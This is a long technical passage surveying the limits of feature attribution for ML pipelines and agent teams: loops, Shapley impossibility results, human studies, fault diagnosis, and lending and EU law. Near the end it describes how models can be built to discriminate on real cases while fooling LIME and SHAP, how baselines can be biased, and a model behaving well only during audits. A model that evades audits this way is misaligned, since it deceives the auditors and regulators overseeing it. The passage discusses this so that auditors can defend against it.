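Consider a writing agent and a reviewing agent that revise a text together. Let $U$ be the quality of the instructions, $X$ the quality of the draft and $Z$ the quality of the comments, with $X = U + 0.5Z$ and $Z = X$. If $U$ goes from 0 to 1, the only consistent solution is $X = 2$. The usual remedy is to unroll the loop, which means giving each component a separate copy for every round:

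$$X_t = U + 0.5\,Z_{t-1},\qquad Z_t = X_t,\qquad Z_0 = 0$$

The draft's quality is 1 in the first round, 1.5 in the second and 1.75 in the third, and it approaches 2 as the rounds continue. The unrolled graph has no loops, so the usual methods work on it, but an analyst who stops after three rounds misses an eighth of the effect.

Unrolling is expensive. Four components have 16 on-off combinations. If they run for ten rounds, there are 40 copies and about 1.1 trillion combinations.

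Treating each run as a separate player also changes what the credits measure. Suppose a search runs once and a reviewer runs in each of two rounds, and the answer is right if the search runs and the reviewer runs in at least one round. With two players, the search and the reviewer get 1/2 each. With the reviewer's two rounds as separate players, the search gets 2/3 and each round gets 1/6, so the reviewer's total falls to 1/3. Both answers are valid, but the second treats the reviewer's rounds as if someone could switch off each one separately, which may not be what the engineer had in mind.

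Agents often stop when they are satisfied, so removing one comment might end the run after two rounds instead of five. The analyst then has to decide what the missing rounds would have passed on. The record must also keep each round separate. Agent traces usually do, but a latency recorded every five minutes, as in the PetShop data, can merge many retries into one number.

### Changing one component and nothing else

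An intervention is supposed to leave every other mechanism unchanged. Paleyes and colleagues give an example where this is doubtful. A data scientist at a fictional coffee retailer has trained a better model of customer demand, but suspects that other services have adapted to the old one.

Suppose the old forecast is always 10 bags too high and the ordering service has learned to subtract 10. When demand is 100 bags, the forecast is 110 and the shop orders 100. If a perfect forecast of 100 replaced the old one, the shop would order only 90. An attribution based on this replacement would credit the old forecast with the better result, which is correct as long as the ordering service doesn't change. But if the service relearns its correction every week, the shortage lasts only a week.

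Paleyes and colleagues suggest estimating the new model's effect from historical data, without a live experiment. The estimate would include adaptation that has already happened but miss any later adaptation. It would also be guesswork for forecasts outside the range the ordering service has received before.

Mixed inputs cause a different problem. Imagine a model with two inputs that are always equal in practice:

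$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 100(x_1 - x_2)$$

For every real case, the second term is zero and the output is just $x_1$. To explain the case (1, 1) against a baseline of (0, 0), independent SHAP also runs the model on (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the outputs are 101 and −100. It credits $x_1$ with 101 and $x_2$ with −100. A model that computed $x_1$ directly would get credits of 1 and 0, although users would see the same output from both models in every real case.

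The credits of 101 and −100 accurately describe the software, which might be useful to a developer, but they are useless for explaining a real decision. A dishonest provider could also fool the explanation method by training a model that discriminates against real applicants but gives innocuous outputs for combinations of inputs that no real applicant would have. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) cites several demonstrations that malicious providers can fool explanation methods.

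### A credit is not a forecast

Even with a perfect graph and realistic replays, you can't predict what will happen when someone changes an input from its credit alone. The two factors of $Y = X_1X_2$ get 1/2 each, although removing either one removes the whole effect. With ten factors, each would get a tenth, and removing any one of them would still reduce the output to zero.

An input can also get credit when changing it would do nothing for the person concerned. Suppose a bank lends only to people with an income and also requires a guarantor from new customers. It refuses a new customer who has a guarantor but no income. If all eight combinations of the three facts are equally common, the average chance of approval is 3/8, and the Shapley values divide the drop from 3/8 to 0 like this:

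| Fact | Credit |
|---|---|
| No income | −5/12 |
| Has a guarantor | +1/12 |
| New customer | −1/24 |

Being a new customer gets negative credit because it counts against applicants who have no guarantor. This applicant has one, so becoming an established customer wouldn't help, whether or not they have an income. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that an irrelevant input can get credit in a model with any number of yes-or-no inputs from three up.

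### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask how much anyone can learn from a credit about a model's behaviour near the current input. Two invented risk models show the difficulty. An applicant has 5 open accounts, and the baseline applicant has 10:

| Open accounts | 4 | 5 (applicant) | 6 | 10 (baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
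| Risk, model A | 40% | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Risk, model B | 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% |

In both models, the number of accounts gets a credit of +20 percentage points, because that is the difference between the applicant and the baseline. But the applicant should close an account under model A and open one under model B, and the credit doesn't show which.

Bilodeau and colleagues turn this into a test. A user sees only the credits and has to decide which of two behaviours the model has near the current input, such as rising or falling. Specificity is the chance of recognising the first behaviour when it is the true one, and sensitivity is the same for the second. Both are worst cases over all the models that behave that way. The main theorem is that

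$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip achieves 0.5 for each, so no rule for reading the credits can guarantee better results than guessing. The theorem has these premises:

- The attribution method is complete, which is another name for efficiency.
- The method is linear, in the sense that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's credit depends only on its own function.
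- The baseline includes some values outside the range of changes that the user cares about.
- The possible models are flexible enough to combine the behaviour in question with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere.

Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough for the theorem to apply. SHAP is complete and linear, and so is integrated gradients, which adds up a model's gradients along the path from the baseline to the input. Shapley Flow and the recursive Shapley value give original inputs their ordinary Shapley values, so the theorem applies to those credits too.

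A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also consider a family of very simple models, $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. At $x = 1$, and for a range of baselines, the credit and the slope have opposite signs between a quarter and half of the time.

They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range. In almost every test, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing when predicting whether raising an input would raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

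Testing the model directly does work if its output can't change faster than some known rate. Enough runs near the current input will then reveal whether the input matters. For ten inputs considered together, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a 1% change in output more than 90% of the time, without false alarms. That many runs is easy for a credit model but infeasible for a team of agents.

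### How have others responded?

Enouen and Liu (*InstaSHAP*, 2025) consider it a mistake to test Shapley values as if they were gradients. In their view, a Shapley value measures how far an input's current value moves the prediction from the average, not the slope of the prediction at that value. They prove that SHAP passes every such test for a class of models if and only if those models have no interactions between inputs.

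The two risk models, which can't have interactions because each has a single input, only appear to contradict this. Enouen and Liu treat the Shapley value as a curve over all possible inputs. For applicants with 4, 5 and 6 accounts, the credits are 10, 20 and 30 points under model A but 30, 20 and 10 under model B, so the curve reveals the direction. A developer can plot that curve, but an applicant can't plot it from a letter with one number.

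Their result also suggests a practical check, which is to train an additive model (a sum of one curve per input) on the same data. If it is as accurate as the original model, SHAP is generally trustworthy on that data. If it is clearly less accurate, interactions between inputs probably matter, and SHAP's credits blur them together. Enouen and Liu found a large accuracy gap of this kind in classifying images of birds.

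In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) attribute the problem to the axioms. They show that for smooth models, any method that is complete and linear and assigns zero to unused inputs must roughly equal the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder that depends on how curved the model is. They propose keeping only linearity. One method they recover this way scores each input by the average prediction when that input is held at its current value and the others vary. This score is 50% for both risk models, so giving up completeness doesn't by itself reveal the direction.

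Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if knowing it narrows the possible models to a less complex set. They prove that, by this standard, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees in general but informative about shallow ones. Gradients are uninformative about smooth functions in general and become informative only if the slopes and curvature are small. So gradients, which did better in some of Bilodeau's tests, aren't reliable either unless the model is known to be simple.

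The same group proposes publishing that missing information. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) describe a bank that refuses a 32-year-old applicant a loan and advises her to raise her balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She plans to save the money over two years, but nobody has told her whether the advice will still hold when she is 34 or if her income rises.

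An explanation card would state this. The sample card, for a decision tree trained on German credit data, advises an applicant to build up savings of 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, the advice stays valid for any larger amount, provided the applicant doesn't open a checking account, but a change of job could invalidate it.

### Rankings that change with retraining

These results all concern one fixed model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider retraining the model. If two inputs are always equal, a model that uses only the first and a model that uses only the second make identical predictions, but their credits are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Which model the developer gets depends on chance in the training process.

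Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning it ranks every pair of inputs without ties. The four-line proof, which they checked with the proof assistant Lean, assumes that equally good models rank the inputs in opposite orders, so how much the result matters depends on how often that happens. In their survey, 68% of 77 public datasets had unstable rankings. They recommend averaging the credits over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where the inputs are interchangeable.

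### Does the error grow with every stage?

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis, presents an impossibility theorem specifically for pipelines. It covers chains in which each stage retrieves documents and a language model then writes a claim. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that the model writes a claim from memory instead of from the documents. According to the theorem, for any attribution method there is some pipeline with $k$ stages on which the expected error is at least

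$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^k$$

For five stages at 5% each, this is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

The proof requires a pipeline in which, at every stage, claims written from memory have exactly the same distribution as claims based on documents, so removing the documents changes nothing that an auditor could measure. The model's internal activations must also not reveal which claims were written from memory. Guo mentions a counting argument for this last requirement but doesn't carry it out.

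Even for this pipeline, the formula derived in the proof gives the chance that at least one stage is wrong, while the theorem defines error as the fraction of wrong edges in the attribution graph. The 23% is therefore the share of runs with at least one mistake. An auditor who always assumes the claim came from the documents will be wrong at 5% of stages, so the expected fraction of wrong edges is 5%, however long the chain is.

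That share also depends on the mistakes being independent. If the same model runs at every stage and relies on memory for the same topics, the mistakes will tend to occur together. The share can range from 5%, if all five mistakes always happen in the same runs, to 25%, if no two ever do.

Ordinary pipelines resemble the construction in that retrieved documents often confirm what a model has already learned, so removing them reveals little. But an auditor can also replace a document with one that gives a different date and see whether the claim changes. The proof doesn't cover this test, because it covers only the presence or absence of documents. Many pipelines also retrieve facts that no model could have memorised, such as an applicant's missed payments. Guo acknowledges that real pipelines without the matching distributions allow better attribution.

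Guo cites an experimental gap of 18.9 percentage points as consistent with the bound, since two stages at 10% would give 19%. However, that gap is the difference between the same method's precision (87.2%) and counterfactual validity (68.3%), not a rate of misattributed stages. The argument does support a weaker claim, that a longer chain gives more opportunities for at least one mistake, so auditors should check each stage separately.

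### Assumptions and their symptoms

| Assumption | Methods that need it | Symptom when it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The graph has every arrow | Shapley Flow, recursive Shapley value, asymmetric and causal Shapley values, noise-based attribution | Credits add up, but changing an input moves the output by more or less than the graph predicts |
| No hidden input feeds several components | Noise-based attribution, any method with equations fitted to data | Several components look faulty at once, or changing a credited variable does nothing |
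| There are no loops | Shapley Flow, recursive Shapley value, G-DeepSHAP, noise-based attribution | The calculation never ends, or the credits depend on the number of unrolled rounds |
| Other components stay the same | Component Shapley values, attribution of changes between periods | The effect of a replacement fades or reverses after other components adapt |
| Mixed inputs are realistic | Independent SHAP, Shapley Flow, replays with components switched off | Huge credits with opposite signs, or components that fail during replays |
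| Credits predict the effect of a change | Any efficient method, if people use it for advice | Changing a highly credited input does nothing or moves the output the wrong way |
| One trained model represents its equally good alternatives | Rankings of correlated inputs | The top input changes after retraining |

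## When can an operator act on such an explanation?

How reliable an explanation has to be depends on what someone will do with it. A method that correctly identifies the faulty service out of 50 in 40% of cases is useful for deciding where to look first, since a random guess would be right only 2% of the time. But an operator who automatically shut down the service it identified would shut down a healthy one in 60% of cases.

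| Decision | Attribution that answers it | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Triage an alert | A ranking of likely causes | Wasted minutes, or a real problem dismissed |
| Repair or switch off a component | The effect of putting the planned replacement in its place | A new outage, with the original fault still there |
| Give reasons to a person affected | Credit traced back to facts about that person, with a stated baseline | Useless advice, and possibly a breach of the law |
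| Assign responsibility after an incident | The actual causes in the trace, and whether each component did its duty | Blame for the wrong party, and a fault nobody fixes |

### Triage an alert

For triage, the credits don't have to add up, because the analyst checks the suspects in order and only the ranking matters. A wrong first suggestion does little harm if the analyst checks it, but it does much more if the analyst finds the explanation plausible and skips the check.

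It's less clear that explanations help. In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) asked 159 people with basic training in explainable machine learning to judge whether a model's alerts were correct. Seeing SHAP credits influenced how they reasoned but did not significantly change their performance. The model's confidence score remained a leading source of evidence.

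In *How Can I Choose an Explainer?*, Jesus, Belém and colleagues (2021) tested three explanation methods with professional fraud analysts reviewing real transactions. The analysts were slowest but most accurate when they had only the transaction data. Adding the model's score lowered their accuracy, and adding explanations recovered only part of the loss. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the study with a design closer to the analysts' real work and found no evidence that the explanations helped.

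### When explanations help and when they mislead

Explanations have worked better in visual inspection. In *Explainable AI Improves Task Performance in Human–AI Collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) gave factory workers and radiologists either a model's predictions alone or the predictions with heat maps. The heat maps raised accuracy by 7.7 percentage points for the factory workers and 4.7 for the radiologists. This is probably because a worker can look at the highlighted spot and see whether there is a defect, whereas a fraud analyst can't check a SHAP value by looking at it.

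Heat maps offer little protection against a bad model, though. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 US hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure, with these results:

| Help from the model | Change from the baseline accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points |
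| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The researchers had built the biased models to rely on irrelevant facts, such as a patient's age, and the models' heat maps highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray. Even with these heat maps, the clinicians did much worse than they would have alone, and the 2.3-point benefit of the heat maps could easily be due to chance.

Explanations can also make people too trusting. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept a model's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Technical training doesn't reliably prevent this. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists using interpretability tools and surveyed another 197. Many relied too heavily on the tools, and few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed.

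Each of these studies explained a single model. Credit traced through several stages is harder for a user to check, so there is little reason to expect better results for pipelines without testing.

### Repair or switch off a component

An engineer who is about to switch off a component needs to know what the pipeline would do with the planned replacement. If traffic would go to a backup server, the null policy should be the backup's output, not an average or a zero. An engineer can check whether the explanation is good enough in four steps:

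1. Plant known faults in a copy of the pipeline, varying their location and size, and count how often the method finds them. Include runs with no fault.
2. Repeat the explanation on unchanged runs to find out how much it varies by chance.
3. Vary the baseline and any uncertain arrows in the graph, and see whether the leading cause stays the same.
4. Replace the suspected component in the copy, rerun it, and compare the result with reruns in which nothing was replaced.

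Testing a method with planted faults takes a fair number of trials. If the method finds 18 of 20 planted faults, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 68% to 99%. Runs without faults matter just as much, because they are needed to estimate how often the method flags healthy components. Suppose 10 of 200 components are faulty, and a method flags 90% of faulty components and 10% of healthy ones. It will flag 9 faulty components and 19 healthy ones, so about two-thirds of its flags will be wrong.

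Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measured both kinds of error in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained image models to rely on planted signals such as a tag, a stripe or a blurred background. The explanations were ineffective at detecting this reliance when users didn't already know which signal to look for, especially if it was a blur. Feature attributions also sometimes pointed to one of these signals when the model didn't use it. A fault library therefore needs some faults that the people reading the explanations haven't been told about.

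In an earlier study, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to judge whether image classifiers were ready for sale. The participants failed to identify defective models from the attributions and relied mainly on whether the predictions looked right. A method can therefore pass the planted-fault test in a laboratory and still not help the people who read its results.

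An easier test is to scramble a model's learned weights and see whether the explanation changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that some popular heat maps barely changed, so those maps couldn't have shown what the model had learned.

Repeating a run can also rule out an apparent effect, as when identical reruns of RiskTagger changed as many grades as the false tags did. The money-laundering audit was designed with similar controls. The third step often changes the answer too, as the choice of comparison group did for the 74-year-old man. If the leading cause depends on a disputed arrow, the engineer should find out whether the arrow exists before repairing anything.

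The fourth step includes reruns without a replacement because some failures go away by themselves. Canale and Soulis found that this happened 27.7% of the time for agents. At that rate, one success after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked, but five successes in a row would happen by chance only about one time in 600.

### How deletion tests can mislead

Many papers replace the fourth step with a deletion test, which removes the inputs with the most credit and measures how much the output changes. This test fails on redundant causes, such as the two loan flags, if it removes them one at a time.

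Unrealistic inputs cause a different error. The model $f = x_1 + 100(x_1 - x_2)$, whose two inputs are always equal in practice, had credits of 101 and −100. Setting $x_2$ to 0 moves the output from 1 to 101. This matches the large negative credit but doesn't confirm it, because the test and the explanation both depend on the model's output for unequal inputs, which never occur.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) measured how much this matters. They removed a random 90% of the pixels from photographs, and a standard network could then classify almost none of them. A new network trained on photographs with the same share of pixels missing reached 63.5% accuracy, compared with 76.7% for intact photographs. The remaining pixels still held most of the useful information, so the first network failed mainly because it had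 not been trained on such images.

One proposed test of an attribution method is to delete the inputs it ranks highest and retrain the model after every deletion. By this test, several widely used methods were no better than a random ranking of pixels. However, the retrained model may rely on different inputs from the original. If two inputs are identical and the original model uses only the first, a retrained model can switch to the second, and deleting the first will appear harmless. Retraining can also teach a model to use the pattern of deletions. If a method tends to delete the payment history of risky applicants, the retrained model can identify those applicants by their missing history.

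A deletion test is most useful when it replaces the deleted value with a realistic one and removes plausible groups of causes as well as single causes. For a repair, the natural replacement is a corrected component, so the test also tries out the repair.

### Safety-critical plants

An operator of a chemical or nuclear plant can't freely experiment on the live system, and a wrong diagnosis could lead someone to shut down the pump that is keeping a reactor cool. *Toward Trustworthy Diagnostic Reasoning for AI-Based Fault Diagnosis in Safety-Critical Systems* (Li and Groth, 2026) argues that a high rate of correct fault labels isn't enough for such decisions. Two models can give the same correct label, one by following how the fault physically spreads and the other by relying on a coincidental pattern in the training data.

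They propose judging the graph itself as part of the safety case, because arrows can mean very different things:

| What an arrow stands for | What it helps with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical similarity | Finding readings that move together | The link may be spurious |
| Physical connection | Showing how the plant is built | Connected parts may not influence each other |
| Assumed route of a fault | Following a fault as it spreads | New faults may take other routes |
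| Function in the plant's goals and flows | Explaining a fault in terms operators use | Experts have to define it |
| Causal effect over time | Locating the root cause | Depends on assumptions and data quality |

For each arrow, an assessor would ask what it represents, what evidence supports it and whether a fault could physically travel along it. The assessor would then judge separately whether the explanation is faithful to the model, fits plausible fault mechanisms and is relevant to the operator's decision.

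Li and Groth also discuss multilevel flow modelling, which describes a plant by its goals and its flows of material and energy. One research group has used it to filter out explanations that don't fit the plant's physical processes. Filtering could prevent some absurd diagnoses, but it could also hide a true cause that the plant's designers never considered, such as a leak between two systems that should be separate. It seems safer to mark explanations that don't fit as doubtful than to remove them.

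The proposals include no experiments or criteria for passing, and the existing evidence is limited. Of the systems that Li and Groth review, one for chemical plants was tested only on selected faults in a standard simulation. Another, for nuclear plants, did well in simulations but had trouble locating root causes. A plant simulator would be a good place to carry out the four steps above, with some fault types withheld from the developers.

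### Give reasons to a person affected

An applicant needs facts about their own case, and the law sets a minimum for what a lender has to tell them. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles refused applicants to a statement of specific reasons. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires these reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. A lender can't omit a principal reason, but it doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, and the regulator doubts that listing more than four reasons would help.

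The commentary also covers a simple pipeline that combines a scoring system with a human reviewer. The reasons given for a refusal must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If the score was inconclusive and the reviewer then refused the loan, the reasons must come from both stages. If a single fact such as a bankruptcy triggered an automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that fact. These rules are closer to actual causation than to Shapley values, which can give credit to a later stage that never ran.

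Within a scoring system, the CFPB accepts two baselines. A lender can rank factors by how far the applicant fell below the average for people who only just passed, or below the average for all applicants. In this invented example, the choice reverses the order of the reasons:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants | Shortfall, just passed | Shortfall, all applicants |
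|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 50 | 70 | 10 | 30 |
| Age of accounts | 25 | 40 | 35 | 15 | 10 |

For a score that simply adds up points, these shortfalls equal the Shapley values, apart from the sign. Either order would be acceptable, though the applicant might draw different conclusions from each.

A legally acceptable reason for a refusal can also be poor advice. If a lender approves scores of 2 or more and an applicant scores 0, both methods could list a fact that lowered the score by only one point. Correcting that fact alone would not get the applicant approved.

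### Would an opaque score be a sufficient reason?

Under Regulation B, a lender can't give as its explanation that an applicant failed to reach a qualifying score on the lender's own system (quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*). The quoted passage doesn't directly address the three-owner loan pipeline, where the score comes from another company and is only one input to the bank's model.

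A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, already requires US lenders to disclose a credit score they relied on and the key factors that lowered it. But the CFPB states in its commentary that listing those factors doesn't satisfy the duty to give specific reasons for a refusal. If a lender refuses someone because of delinquent debts, it must give that as the reason. A letter that attributed 0.20 of the applicant's excess risk to "credit score" would give even less detail than the key factors, so it very probably wouldn't be enough.

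Passing the credit back to the facts behind the score would be much better, provided the result is accurate. If an approximate method credits the wrong fact, the resulting reason would be specific but false.

The regulator used to have more explicit guidance on this. CFPB (2022), a circular, confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify the reasons accurately. Circular 2023-03 added that lenders can't rely on a sample checklist if its reasons don't fit the case. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The withdrawal didn't change the underlying law or the commentary. A later CFPB rule, in force since 21 July 2026, amended other parts of Regulation B, including those on disparate impact, and its summary doesn't mention refusal notices.

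*What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado must show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan, and give them a way to correct mistakes. This requires banks to disclose lineage rather than attribution. The full list may not show which entry mattered, but it would let a customer find an error that a list of four reasons left out.

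### What European law requires

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. According to the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the deployer, here the bank, must provide them. The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision must also be based on a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes systems for assessing people's creditworthiness but not those for detecting financial fraud. Article 86 excludes critical infrastructure, so it is of little use for the safety-critical plants above.

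*Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists 2 August 2026 as the article's start date, the day from which most of the Act applies. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation published on EUR-Lex, moved the start of the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027, but it didn't postpone Article 86. The right therefore formally applies already, though the classification it depends on does not yet.

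The amended Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed rules apply, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. On the most natural reading, a private bank's duties under Article 86 begin in December 2027 at the earliest, and may never begin for an older system without significant design changes. A bank that relies on this reading takes some legal risk.

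Data protection law already applies, however. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes a case in which an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of a score from another company, Dun & Bradstreet. The court ruled that the customer must be able to understand which personal data were used in the automated decision and how, and that handing over the algorithm isn't enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may have.

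In an earlier ruling, from 2023, the court decided that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, as Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. An applicant whose lender says the score was decisive could therefore also ask the scoring company for an explanation.

Under Article 86, the same statement might describe the score's role, but it would hardly give the main elements of the decision. The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively, which an unexplained score doesn't do.

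The Court of Justice of the European Union also suggested telling people how much different personal data would have changed the result. Shapley credits don't measure the effect of such an intervention. To find it, the scoring company would have to run its model on the changed data, and the lender would then have to run its own model on the new score.

### Can someone manipulate the credits?

A company that explains its own decisions may have an interest in what the explanation shows. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed that a model can discriminate by race or gender on real cases while giving unbiased outputs on the altered inputs that LIME and SHAP generate to probe it. The models did this by first detecting which kind of input they had received. The technique worked less well against SHAP than against LIME.

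An attacker can also distort an explanation without changing the model, by choosing the comparison cases used as the baseline. In *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) selected cases that were hard to distinguish from a fair sample but reduced a sensitive feature's credit by up to 90%. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed that changes to an image too small to notice can make its heat map display almost any chosen pattern while the prediction stays nearly the same. Smoothing the network's calculations made this harder.

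When a pipeline has several owners, conservation doesn't stop one of them from altering the attribution. If the bank sends 0.20 of credit to a scoring company, the company can move 0.05 from one fact to another and the total will still be 0.20. The bank can't detect this from the numbers alone.

Auditors can defend themselves by drawing their own baseline sample and by submitting pairs of realistic applicants who differ in only one respect. On-manifold SHAP also avoids artificial mixtures, but it can credit features the model never uses. Auditors should have the company commit to a model version, baseline and method before it learns which cases they will test. The company should also let them rerun a sample, since a model that behaves well only during an audit would otherwise pass.

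### Assign responsibility after an incident

An operator investigating which components actually caused a particular outcome needs the complete trace and a test that handles both preemption and redundant causes. Shapley values can fail under preemption, and but-for tests can fail when causes are redundant.

Even the right causal measure doesn't determine who should pay. Suppose two suppliers each send a bank a false flag, and the bank loses 90,000 by refusing a good customer. The Shapley value would assign 45,000 to each supplier, even if the bank required both flags to refuse a customer. In that case, either supplier could have prevented the loss alone, which a court might consider important. Degrees of responsibility would reflect that, but they can't serve as shares of the damages.

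The choice of rule can decide a dispute. In the earlier shop example, the price rise cost 40 in revenue if it came before the change in demand and 20 if it came after, so the person who set the price would prefer the second figure. Companies that share a pipeline should therefore agree on the graph, null policies and method in their contracts, before they know which of them the result will favour.

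A language model's reading of the log is not enough to assign blame, because the best graph-based methods still identified the wrong step in almost half of short agent runs. Investigators can use the reading to decide what to replay first. They should also allow for the possibility that no component broke a rule, because a procedure that always assigns blame will eventually assign it to a component that followed the rules.
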